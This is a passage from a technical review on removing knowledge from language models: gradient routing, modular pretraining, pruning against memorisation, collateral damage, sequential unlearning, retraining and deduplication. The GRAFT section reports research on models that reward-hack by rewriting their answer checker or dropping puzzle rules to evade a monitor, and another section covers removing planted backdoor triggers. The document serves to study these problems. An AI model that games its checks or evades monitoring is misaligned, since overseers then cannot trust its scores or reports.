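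With strict masking, the pruned model performed on other subjects as if it had lost about 5% of its training compute (the paper also gives 6%). On medicine, chemistry and earth science, which overlap with biology, it performed as if it had lost 38%.

Shilov and colleagues then trained the pruned model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a normal model did. They did the same with a model treated with RMU and with two models that had trained on less of Wikipedia. These last two are the controls that a relearning test needs, although the articles they trained on probably still contained some biology.

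| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology or related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The pruned model needed seven times as much training as the RMU model and about two thirds as much biology text as the original data contained. By this test, it had lost biology about as thoroughly as models never trained on the labelled articles.

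Part of this resistance could come from the pruned model being slightly worse in general. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier versions of the two control models that matched it on general knowledge. The pruned model still recovered at about the same rate as the one trained without biology articles, though it improved faster at first. They infer that the method removes some of the knowledge only superficially.

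### Removable modules for several subjects

One training run can also prepare a model so that several subjects can be removed separately. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate group of neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, which gives 16 possible versions of the model.

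Their method, GRAM, relaxes the strict mask. A text on virology always updates the virology module, and in this experiment it also updated the ordinary weights half the time. A random module was also switched on for one in five batches of general text, so that the ordinary weights learned to work both with and without the modules.

Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of text on the subject restored little more than the same fine-tuning taught a model trained without it. This attack was much milder than the one in the biology experiment, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to succeed at least partly.

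Gradient routing again had its clearest advantage when labels were missing. With only half of the data labelled, the pruned model was as good at the removed subjects as a normal model 60% of the way through training. The figure was 85% for a model trained without the labelled texts, and also for a method that trains on the remaining data and then teaches each subject through separate LoRA weights. When all the labels were present, the LoRA method did about as well as GRAM.

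The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest. The gap between the pruned model and a normal one on the removed subject widened with size. In a shorter account of the work, Roland and colleagues add that larger pruned models still do better on the removed subjects than smaller ones, so a developer who needs to keep a dangerous ability below a fixed level can't count on the widening gap. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and notes that no Claude model uses the method.

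Other work from 2026 targets units smaller than a subject. The method in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse masks to isolate many individual facts, according to Roland and colleagues. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) proposes storing what an image model learns about each training picture in an external memory, so that deleting a picture's entry removes its influence without changing the weights.

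### What the developer must know in advance

All of these methods require developers to decide, before or during training, what might later need to be removed. They can foresee that virology might be a risk. It is much harder to plan for a request to erase one person's records, which may arrive years later and concern text that nobody labelled. Memorization Sinks needs only a record of which passages are copies of one another, but it offers no clean way to delete a single passage.

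The choice of labels also limits what deletion can achieve. Some dangerous abilities draw on the same knowledge as useful ones, so deleting a virology module won't remove an ability that the model can derive from general biology. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could restore some removed knowledge by supplying it in the prompt.

These methods are almost no help with models that have already been trained, because the content is spread over weights that nobody reserved for it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial exception called GRAFT, which controls what a finished model learns in further training. GRAFT freezes the original weights and adds two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. It is meant to remove cheating, where a model earns a high score in training without doing the task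 as intended.

In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved number puzzles and also returned the program that checked its answers. It could cheat by rewriting the check so that any answer passed, by dropping the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor could detect only the rewritten check. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped rewriting the check but dropped the rule in about 26% of its answers instead. With GRAFT, flagged answers kept their reward but updated only the neurons due for deletion. The model cheated in 4.7% of its answers before this training, in up to 38% before the deletion, and in 1.6% afterwards. When the researchers trained it without this restriction and then deleted the same neurons, it still cheated in about 22%.

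Absorption probably doesn't explain this success. The model was already earning full reward with the trick the monitor could detect and never took up the other tricks, so there was little undetected cheating to absorb. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests, they did not find the clear difference in update sizes between the two sets of neurons that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

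They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the solutions involved cheating, and a fifth of those had a label. When both models were instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the pruned model never did, while the original cheated on about 30%. The result comes from a single training run, and the benefit was much less clear without the instruction to cheat.

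GRAFT can also delete useful skills, because unflagged answers update both sets of neurons. In small test environments, leaving out the extra training that prepares the model for deletion reduced its performance on the intended task to almost zero in two of six cases. Because the original weights stay frozen, the method also cannot delete a phone number or passage that the model memorised before the new neurons were added.

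## What else the model loses, and what limits the loss

Pruning damages anything else in the model that depends on the removed weights, and a developer seldom knows in advance what that is. Some of the best evidence comes from unlearning by fine-tuning, which has the same problem because abilities overlap.

### Why removing one thing harms another

Many weights serve several purposes. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, pruned the image generator Stable Diffusion to remove up to ten objects at once. For each object, they compared each weight's response to prompts with and without it, such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table", and marked the weights that responded more strongly when the object was included. Removing every weight marked for at least one object severely degraded the pictures, because a small group of weights responded to most or all of the objects. Their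 method therefore keeps any weight marked for at least a set share of the objects. With ten objects and a share of one half, for example, it removes only the weights marked for one to four objects. The rule doesn't help when there is only one object to remove.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* measured how much this overlap harms performance on other subjects. Its six models differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking to separate biology from other subjects. At the same level of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the ordinary model under two of the three unlearning methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. Losses were larger in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in subjects further from biology, partly because the retain set did not include those three.

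A few weights affect almost everything a model does. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed between one and six weights in each of five language models, at positions an earlier study had identified from unusually large activations. Removing a single weight from Mistral 7B lowered its accuracy on school science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the same as guessing. Zeroing two of the largest weights in five other models hardly changed performance, so critical weights can't be identified by size alone. Weights of this kind might explain why Llama 2 broke down so suddenly when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned slightly more of it.

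The curvature edit damaged the model's recall of rare facts and its arithmetic, which few training examples depend on, and pruning for compression has a similar effect. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that pruning harmed a model's recall of facts from training much more than its use of information in the prompt. When the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, pruning could remove 70% of the weights before accuracy fell by more than 5%. Accuracy sometimes rose, perhaps because the model's weaker memory interfered less with its use of the prompt.

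Other evidence on rarity is mixed. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) trained a small classifier to identify parts of speech from the internal representations of pruned models. Pruning up to 40% of the weights hardly affected accuracy on words that were common in the classifier's training data, but reduced it more on rare ones. Among those rare words, frequency in the language model's own training data made little difference until pruning reached 70%. Some of the apparent loss may therefore have come from the classifier.

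*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three small language models, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features. Pruning mostly destroyed features that were often active and preserved rarely active ones. But recalling a fact may require many features and weights to work together, so a model could keep its rare features and still lose rare facts.

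### Pruning that targets nothing in particular

Pruning for compression makes models recite less of their training data, although it uses no forget set. One reason is that a single wrong token spoils an exact recitation. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 72% of 32-token passages without an error. At 93%, it will complete only about 10%. Slight general damage to the model can therefore look like a large reduction in memorisation.

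In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest weights from five Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, then tested how many of 5,000 training sequences each model could still reproduce. They pruned 10% to 15% of the weights in the smallest model and 35% to 45% in the largest. The table gives averages for the largest model.

| Where they pruned | Sequences recited | Perplexity |
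|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.2% | 7.42 |
| Every layer, by the same share | 1.6% | 8.06 |
| The whole model, ranked together | 1.4% | 8.20 |
| Attention layers only | 0.8% | 10.79 |
| First quarter of the layers | 1.2% | 8.79 |
| Last quarter of the layers | 1.0% | 8.33 |

Pruning the attention layers reduced recitation most, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that these layers store a considerable amount of information. But pruning them also damaged the model most overall, which could explain the drop in recitation even if attention has no special role in memorisation. Random pruning that raised perplexity by the same amount would have been a useful control.

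Some of the figures are also unreliable. The same unpruned 410-million-parameter model reproduced about 1.5% of the sequences in the tests of lighter pruning but 0.5% in the tests of heavier pruning. That difference is about as large as the apparent effect of the lighter pruning.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Memorization in LLMs via Weight Pruning*, provide evidence that the choice of weights matters more than their number. They trained masks that removed 30% of a model's weights. One mask only had to preserve performance on ordinary web text, another also had to suppress memorised passages, and a third had to strengthen them. They tested the masks on 1,000 passages that they had not used in training. These are the results for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, alongside two standard compression methods:

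| Version of the model | Exact recitation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 49.4% | 20.1 |
| Smallest weights removed | 2.6% | 27.0 |
| Wanda, used for compression | 21.5% | 21.4 |
| Mask for ordinary text only | 0.3% | 23.1 |
| Mask that suppresses recitation | 0.0% | 23.1 |
| Mask that strengthens recitation | 51.0% | 21.7 |

With the strengthening mask, the model recited slightly more than before, even though 30% of its weights had been removed. The mask for ordinary text almost stopped recitation, although nothing in its training discouraged recitation. Ni and colleagues attribute the drop to better general performance after pruning, but this model's perplexity got worse. A simpler explanation is that the memorised passages depended partly on weights that are rarely used for ordinary web text, so nothing in the mask's training favoured keeping them.

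In the GPT-Neo models, the masks seemed to improve perplexity greatly, from 209 to 31 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. But before pruning, that model scored much worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter one, which had a perplexity of 105. The test may have suited these models badly, and training the masks may have adapted the models to it.

### Removing more than half of the attention heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed attention heads that a model did not seem to need, and then measured how much it still recited. They used no memorised text to choose the heads:

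1. Multiply the output of each head by a gate, which is 1 if the head is on and 0 if it is off. Start with every head on, and keep the model's weights fixed.
2. Train a score for each gate on text from a benchmark, using the straight-through gradient.
3. Over 1,000 training steps, record which heads are on and off when the model does best relative to the original on a batch of text.
4. Remove the heads that are off in that configuration.

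Training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\;L_{\text{gated}}-L_{\text{original}}-\log r\big)+\lambda\sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

where *L* is the error on the benchmark text, $\alpha_h$ is the score for head *h*, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The head is on if that number is above 0.5. The constant *r* is the largest acceptable ratio of the new perplexity to the old one. They set it to 1, so the first term penalises any increase in error, while the second rewards switching heads off.

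The control was to remove the same number of heads at random and average the results of five attempts. The table shows how many memorised sequences the models reproduced when the prompt and the continuation were both 32 tokens long. The benchmark was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Heads removed | Sequences recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | None | 5,540 | 10.08 |
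| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200, by trained gates | 473 | 9.16 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200, at random | 330 | 146.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | None | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024, by trained gates | 3,500 | 6.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024, at random | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Random removal reduced recitation in GPT-2-XL even more than the trained gates did, but it ruined the model. A broken model recites almost nothing, so a low count is weak evidence of success unless the model is also shown to still work. The Pythia-6.9B result is more persuasive because the trained gates left fewer recitations than random removal and did not worsen perplexity on the benchmark.

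The figure of 330 is doubtful. In a second experiment, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed only 558 randomly chosen heads from GPT-2-XL, yet they report the same recitation counts at all three prompt lengths. One set of counts is presumably a copying error.

The second experiment used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, to choose the heads. Removing the 558 heads that the gates selected cut recitation to 1,133 sequences, while accuracy on LAMBADA rose slightly, from 61.3% to 61.5%. The two benchmarks led to different selections of heads, and removing either selection reduced recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is spread across the attention heads rather than confined to a few.

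A more serious weakness is that they measured quality on the benchmark they used to pick the heads, although on separate passages. Choosing which of 1,200 heads to keep is a form of training on that benchmark. The improvement from 10.08 to 9.16 may therefore come from the model adapting to Wikipedia articles, perhaps at the expense of something else. They do not report how choosing heads with one benchmark affected performance on the other, and they acknowledge that both may fail to reflect abilities such as factual recall.

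The pruned model also showed signs of the memorised text. Before pruning, GPT-2-XL's top token scored on average 7.68 higher than the runner-up on memorised sequences and 2.02 higher on other text. After pruning, the gaps fell to 3.86 and 1.76. A gap of 3.86 still makes the top token about 47 times as likely as the runner-up, so the model may retain much of the memory.

### What limits the damage

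Adding a retain-set term to the pruning objective can greatly reduce the loss of accuracy on other data. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on number sequences with a planted trigger. Subnet, a pruning method without the term, reduced the trigger's success from 99.5% to 1.1% but also lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences from 97.0% to 61.6%. BalancedSubnet, which adds the term, removed the trigger completely and kept accuracy at 96.8%.

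Adding more examples to the retain set may not prevent the remaining damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used another language model to grade a treated model's answers from 1 to 10. They added questions the treated model had answered badly to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, three times in total. The average grade on harmless questions close to the removed content went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7. Each round also left new questions that the model could no longer answer.

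Limiting how far training raises the error on memorised text also helps. To suppress recitation, Ni and colleagues raised this error only to a chosen threshold. When they set the threshold far above the model's ordinary error, the error on ordinary text rose towards it too. They also tried an objective that kept rewarding higher error on the memorised passages, and the perplexity of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text rose from 23.5 to 61.9. They conclude that larger models probably use some of the same weights to recite memorised text and to handle ordinary text, which would make it almost impossible to separate the two by selecting weights.

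Removing fewer and smaller parts of a model usually does less harm. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) found that removing single weights worked "dramatically better" than removing whole neurons. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the best weight-level methods reduced memorisation in Pythia models more than the best neuron-level ones. Deng and colleagues removed less than 0.3% of the image generator's weights. But removing even a single weight can damage a model, as it did in Mistral 7B.

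The choice of layer matters too. In all five Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, pruning the last quarter of the layers reduced recitation more than pruning the first quarter, and raised perplexity less. But later layers are not always safe to remove. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) removed whole layers from a small language model that originally solved 80% of one type of problem. Without layer 5, the model still solved 74%. Without layers 5 and 17 it solved 26%, and without layers 15 and 17 it solved only 6%.

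### Repair training

Developers often train a pruned model briefly to restore what it has lost. This can help, but the result depends heavily on the training. In another *Scalpel and Brush* experiment, the model solved 88% of problems of the same type before layer 5 was removed and 70% afterwards. Training about 88,000 weights on reference answers reduced its success rate to zero. A different repair, which changed about 131,000 weights in the layer before the removed one, brought the rate to 76%.

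Repair can also bring back the unwanted content, even if the training examples are harmless. Ko and colleagues took a model that no longer gave harmful answers in their test and trained it only on harmless questions that it had answered badly since the unlearning. Its average grade on questions close to the removed content rose from 3.5 to more than 7, about the same as before the unlearning. But the share of harmful answers also rose, to 10% with ordinary training and 90% with training that matched the model's output probabilities to a reference. The unlearning had used fine-tuning, but relearning after pruning carries the same risk.

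Repair does not always have this effect. For planted triggers in image and speech recognisers, fine-tuning on clean data after pruning removed more of the trigger than pruning alone. A developer should therefore test for the unwanted content again after the repair, because an earlier result is weak evidence about the model that people will use.

### When removal requests accumulate

The harm can grow faster than the number of weights removed. Suppose that ten weights compensate for one another like the pair in the earlier example. The first removal raises the error by 0.05, the second by another 0.15 and the tenth by another 0.95. Removing all ten raises the error by 5, which is ten times the sum of the increases from removing each weight alone.

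Language models show a similar pattern. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared carrying out removal requests one after another with carrying out each separately. At similar levels of forgetting, the successive removals did more damage, and the extra damage grew with each request. The paper calls this "cascading degradation". In *FIT to Forget* (2026), a single removal by gradient ascent had little effect on Llama 3 8B, but performance fell rapidly within 25 successive requests.

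Even a constant percentage loss compounds over repeated unlearning requests. A model that loses 3% of its performance with each request would keep only about 54% of its original performance after 20 requests. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, the loss per request is often much greater than 3%. The review mentions the alternative of removing all the data from past and current requests together each time a new request arrives. But that requires the developer to keep the data from earlier requests, which may be what people asked the company to delete.

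*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out that using different weights for each request doesn't keep the effects of the changes separate. In the ten-weight example, the problem remains even though each removal affects a different weight. The paper's method instead restricts each update so that, to a first approximation, it does not undo earlier removals. The paper reports that this preserves more of the model's ability.

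A model may also lose less of its other knowledge because less of the unwanted content was removed. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied the unlearning method SimNPO to four successive requests to remove news articles. Between the first request and the fourth, the score for retained knowledge fell by 37.1% with SimNPO alone and by 3.0% with an added term that separates the model's internal representation of the forget set from that of other text. With the added term, however, the forgetting score also fell, from 0.839 to 0.604, while with SimNPO alone it rose from 0.556 to 1.000. After four requests, the two versions had similar overall scores.

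None of these sequential tests used pruning. A developer who prunes can combine several requests into one mask, but Deng and colleagues found that this badly damages an image generator unless the mask spares the shared weights.

### How to measure the damage

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can barely change even when pruning severely damages rare knowledge. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a rare fact, and pruning lowers the probability of the correct token in those places from 0.5 to 0.001. The model has effectively lost those facts, but perplexity rises by only about 0.6%. A fair check therefore needs to test common facts, rare facts and arithmetic separately.

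Standard tests measure only part of what the model loses. Ni and colleagues tested their 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on seven sets of questions, and the mask that suppresses recitation lowered the average score only from 48.6% to 48.0%. But the score on one set, yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 63.2% to 59.6%. None of the sets specifically tested arithmetic or rare facts.

Multiple-choice questions can also miss a loss of fluency. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two critical weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to about 42,000, so the model could hardly have written coherent text. It still answered 60.5% of the school science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Testers should also grade full answers written by the model.

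Harmless knowledge close to the removed content needs a separate test, because a general benchmark can miss damage to it. Ko and colleagues examined a model from which RMU had removed hazardous biology. Its accuracy on MMLU had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%, but its average grade on 105 harmless questions related to the removed material had fallen from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of its answers received the lowest possible grade. It could not coherently answer a question about how virology relates to other sciences.

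The paper also reports that 98.7% of answers to a different set of questions received the lowest grade. Ko and colleagues trained a second model to find questions that the treated model would answer badly, and kept the worst cases. The result shows that such questions exist, but not how often an ordinary user would ask one. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ConceptGuard, BLUR and PreUnlearn as recent benchmarks for closely related content.

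In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage spreads. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten topics, and used gradient ascent to remove each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested the model on the removed passages, other passages about the same topic, and passages about different topics.

| Text tested | Rise in perplexity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
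|---|---|---|---|
| Removed passages | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Different topics | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage was smaller for more distant topics but did not disappear. Two other methods raised perplexity much less, by at most 1.65 times even on the removed passages. Su and colleagues attribute the larger effect of gradient ascent to its lack of a retain-set term, but the other methods may also have removed less. To allow for such differences, they divide the damage to other text by the effect on the forget set:

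$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\text{ on other text}}{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\text{ on the forget set}}$$

A value of 0 means no damage to the other text, and 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. The ratio calculated from the averages in the table is about 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for different topics. Su and colleagues could also predict much of the variation in this ratio before any unlearning, mainly from how similar the two sets of text were. On a topic they had not used to train the predictor, their best version explained 71% of the variation.

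## Cost and results beside fine-tuning, retraining and deduplication

Instead of pruning, a developer can fine-tune the finished model, train a new one without the unwanted content, or clean the data before training. Pruning is worth its side effects only if these alternatives are slower, more harmful or less lasting.

### Seventeen methods on small models

Sakarvadia and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing seventeen methods on the same small models. Eleven of the methods prune a finished model, three fine-tune it, and three change the original training to discourage memorisation. The language models had four layers and 7.2 million parameters, and were trained on Wikipedia articles with planted content. One training set included 1,000 passages with random errors, which appeared 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Another included texts with a trigger token that taught the model to repeat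 one fixed token.

Fine-tuning consisted of five more passes over the rest of the training data, corrected versions of the planted texts, or both. The table gives each method's results at its best setting, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Altered passages recited | Perplexity | Seconds | Trigger success | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 13.1% | 56.9 | – | 100% | 63.2 | – |
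| Fine-tuning, rest of the data | 0% | 51.7 | 3,647 | 0% | 57.6 | 3,649 |
| Fine-tuning, corrected texts | 0% | 74.8 | 5 | 0% | 79.9 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning, both | 0% | 51.8 | 3,650 | 0% | 57.9 | 3,761 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 93 | 0% | 71.9 | 918 |
| Subnet | 0% | 60.4 | 0.7 | 96.8% | 109.8 | 0.2 |
| Durable | 0.2% | 58.8 | 0.6 | 93.5% | 190.0 | 0.3 |
| Durable, whole model ranked together | 0.4% | 71.5 | 0.4 | 100% | 612.5 | 0.4 |
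| Greedy | 0% | 70.9 | 53 | 95.1% | 105.2 | 531 |
| Approximate curvature | 1.3% | 58.9 | 978 | 100% | 63.1 | 937 |
| Zero | 0% | 57.3 | 27 | 100% | 63.0 | 58 |
| Activations | 0% | 58.9 | 0.6 | 100% | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Slopes at several points | 0% | 64.5 | 1,004 | 100% | 63.1 | 2,385 |
| Slimming mask | 0% | 62.1 | 1.2 | 100% | 63.0 | 58 |
| Hard Concrete mask | 0% | 69.9 | 1.2 | 100% | 63.0 | 1.6 |

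Eight of the pruning methods completely stopped the model from reciting the altered passages. BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask while protecting other text, did the least damage by a tiny margin. Zero, which selects neurons one at a time, took less than a third as long and left the model with almost the same perplexity.

Fine-tuning on the rest of the data took 39 times as long as BalancedSubnet but produced a better model, with a perplexity of 51.7. Some of that improvement probably comes from the extra training. A pruned model might also have improved with another hour of training on the same articles. Fine-tuning on the corrected texts alone took a few seconds but raised perplexity by more than a quarter in both tests.

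The methods differed much more clearly on the trigger. Ten of the eleven pruning methods left it working at least 93% of the time, and several of those also ruined the model. (Zero and the Slimming mask have identical results in this test, so one set is probably a copying error.) BalancedSubnet removed the trigger but raised perplexity by 14%, while fine-tuning on the rest of the data removed it and lowered perplexity by 9%. Fine-tuning took four times as long but, unlike BalancedSubnet, needed no examples of the trigger.

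On models trained on number sequences, the difference in time was smaller. Fine-tuning on both kinds of data removed all the planted content in about 27 seconds and left accuracy at 97%. BalancedSubnet took 6 seconds and lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points.

None of the three training-time methods worked well on the language models. Models trained with loss truncation, which skips the examples with the highest error, still recited 12.9% of the altered passages. Those trained with a penalty on large singular values in the weight matrices recited 16.5%. Example-tied dropout stopped the recitation but left a model that could not predict ordinary text.

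The published table lists trigger success rates of only 13.6% for loss truncation and 16.5% for the singular-value penalty, although according to the text neither method substantially prevented memorisation. These rates nearly match those for the altered passages, so they may come from the wrong experiment.

### Larger models and the search for settings

Sakarvadia and colleagues also applied eight of the pruning methods to two larger Pythia models. They used 505 passages per model and generated 40-token continuations.

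| Method | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B | Seconds, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 | 233 |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 | 415 |
| Activations | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 | 21 |
| Slimming mask | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 |
| Hard Concrete mask | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 | 58 |
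| Durable | 6.9% | 35.5 | 6.1% | 33.1 | 10 |
| Durable, whole model | 5.0% | 48.0 | 4.6% | 38.7 | 438 |
| Greedy | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 | 36,314 |

BalancedSubnet offers the best compromise here, but the larger Pythia model still reproduced 33 of the 505 passages, and its perplexity rose by 17%. BalancedSubnet also zeroed roughly 2% to 10% of the weights in the Pythia models, or at least 138 million in the larger one, while most of the other weight-level methods zeroed less than 0.01%.

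Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that pruning methods vastly outperform fine-tuning, but they did not fine-tune the Pythia models. Their conclusion is therefore based on the small models, where fine-tuning was slower but preserved quality better. Their version of fine-tuning is also impractical for large models, which are usually trained on most of their data about once. Five more passes over nearly all of that data would take about five times as much compute as the original training. A developer would have to use much less data, and the comparison doesn't show how well that would work.

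The times in both tables also exclude the search for good settings. For BalancedSubnet, the researchers tried 72 combinations of eight shares of weights, three lengths of training and three values of λ. If every combination took as long as the best one, the search would take almost two hours for the altered passages, 18 hours for the trigger and nearly five hours for the larger Pythia model. These figures are rough because the training length varied from 1 to 20 passes. Fine-tuning also requires choosing settings, but on the small models a full search for BalancedSubnet could easily take longer than one fine-tuning run.

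Electricity use is modest. Sakarvadia and colleagues estimate that their 1,216 runs on Pythia models used 1.35 kilowatt-hours each on average, including a generous allowance for failed runs. At that rate, 72 runs would use about 97 kilowatt-hours.

### What retraining costs and what it guarantees

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

$$C\approx 6ND$$

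where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Backpropagation takes about twice as many operations again, which brings the total to six.

Retraining a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of OLMo-2 7B, takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. The curvature edit collects its statistics from about 20 million tokens, and one forward and backward pass over them takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 200,000 times fewer. On a processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, retraining would take about 13 years and collecting the statistics about 35 minutes. Activation scores need no backward pass, so computing them takes about a third as many operations for the same text.

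This comparison leaves out most of the work of pruning, which includes finding settings, testing for the content in several ways, measuring the damage and perhaps repairing the model. Still, even a thousand passes of that size would use only half a percent of the compute needed for retraining. More importantly, it ignores that one retraining run can handle every removal request received so far, while the damage from successive edits can accumulate. But retraining requires the original data, and the developer must repeat any later fine-tuning.

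Boglioni and colleagues call retraining without the private records the most straightforward solution, but infeasible because of its cost. Whether it is feasible depends on the size of the model and the budget. The same rule gives about 2.4 × 10²² operations for training a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and academic groups have trained such models from scratch for memorisation research.

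Retraining gives a guarantee that no other method offers. The deleted texts had no influence on the new weights, so an attacker cannot recover anything from the weights that the model could have learned only from those texts. However, the guarantee covers only what the developer deleted, and a search for exact matches would miss near-copies. Cooper and colleagues count near-copies of a training text as part of the training data, because the model has seen their content even if the formatting or a few tokens differ.

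In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers picked 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B had memorised, replaced every piece of training data that contained an exact copy, and trained a new model. Given 25 tokens of context, the new model still reproduced the next 25 exactly for a significant share of the sequences. Some of these sequences may have survived in the data as near-copies, and others may be predictable from similar text, in which case there are no copies left to remove.

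### Deduplication

Deduplication takes much less compute to reduce memorisation, but it has to happen before training. It helps because a model usually needs to see a text repeatedly before it can recite it. Experiments by Yoon and colleagues support this and suggest why removing memorised text after training is so difficult. In these experiments, more than half of the interventions that made a model produce memorised tokens relied only on components for general language modelling.

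The standard methods come from Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. In C4, a widely used collection of web pages, they found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that appeared more than 60,000 times. They cleaned the data in two ways. Their exact method looks for strings of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document and deletes the extra copies. Their approximate method compares whole documents by the sets of five-word sequences they contain:

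$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets, and *J* is the share of sequences that the documents have in common. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the method computes short signatures and looks for partial matches between them. A pair becomes a candidate for removal with probability

$$P=1-\left(1-J^{20}\right)^{450}$$

Suppose two documents of 100 words differ in one word near the middle. Each contains 96 sequences, and the change affects five of them, so *J* is about 0.90 and the method is almost certain to flag the pair. If four well-separated words differ, *J* falls to about 0.66 and the probability of flagging the pair falls to 9%. The exact method would also miss this pair if the changes were evenly spaced, since no identical stretch would be 50 tokens long.

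Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on original and deduplicated data, then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. With the original data, 1.93% of the output tokens belonged to 50-token copies of training text. This fell to 0.19% with approximate deduplication and 0.14% with exact deduplication. Perplexity on new text was no worse. Deduplication also made the datasets up to 19% smaller, which reduced the compute needed for training.

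*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that, in the models tested, a sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. The researchers also generated a million samples from each of two models, one trained on C4 and the other on a deduplicated version of it. With deduplication, the number of distinct 400-character training sequences in the output fell from 1,427,212 to 68,090.

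### What deduplicated models still memorise

Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication reduced memorisation of sequences with up to about 100 copies in the original data, but not of those with more. They suspect that deduplication missed some near-copies. Like Kandpal and colleagues, they tested models from Lee, Ippolito and colleagues' study, so the three sets of results are not independent.

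According to *Merlin* (2026), earlier research found that near-copies contribute to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. They are also harder to search for at scale. *FOLD* (2026) notes that this is a particular problem for collections that keep growing, and proposes a faster search for likely matches.

Other results suggest that the benefit of deduplication depends on the training run. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that Pythia models trained on deduplicated data memorised only slightly less than those trained on the original data. The deduplicated models made about one and a half passes over their data, and the paper suggests that this repetition may have offset the benefit.

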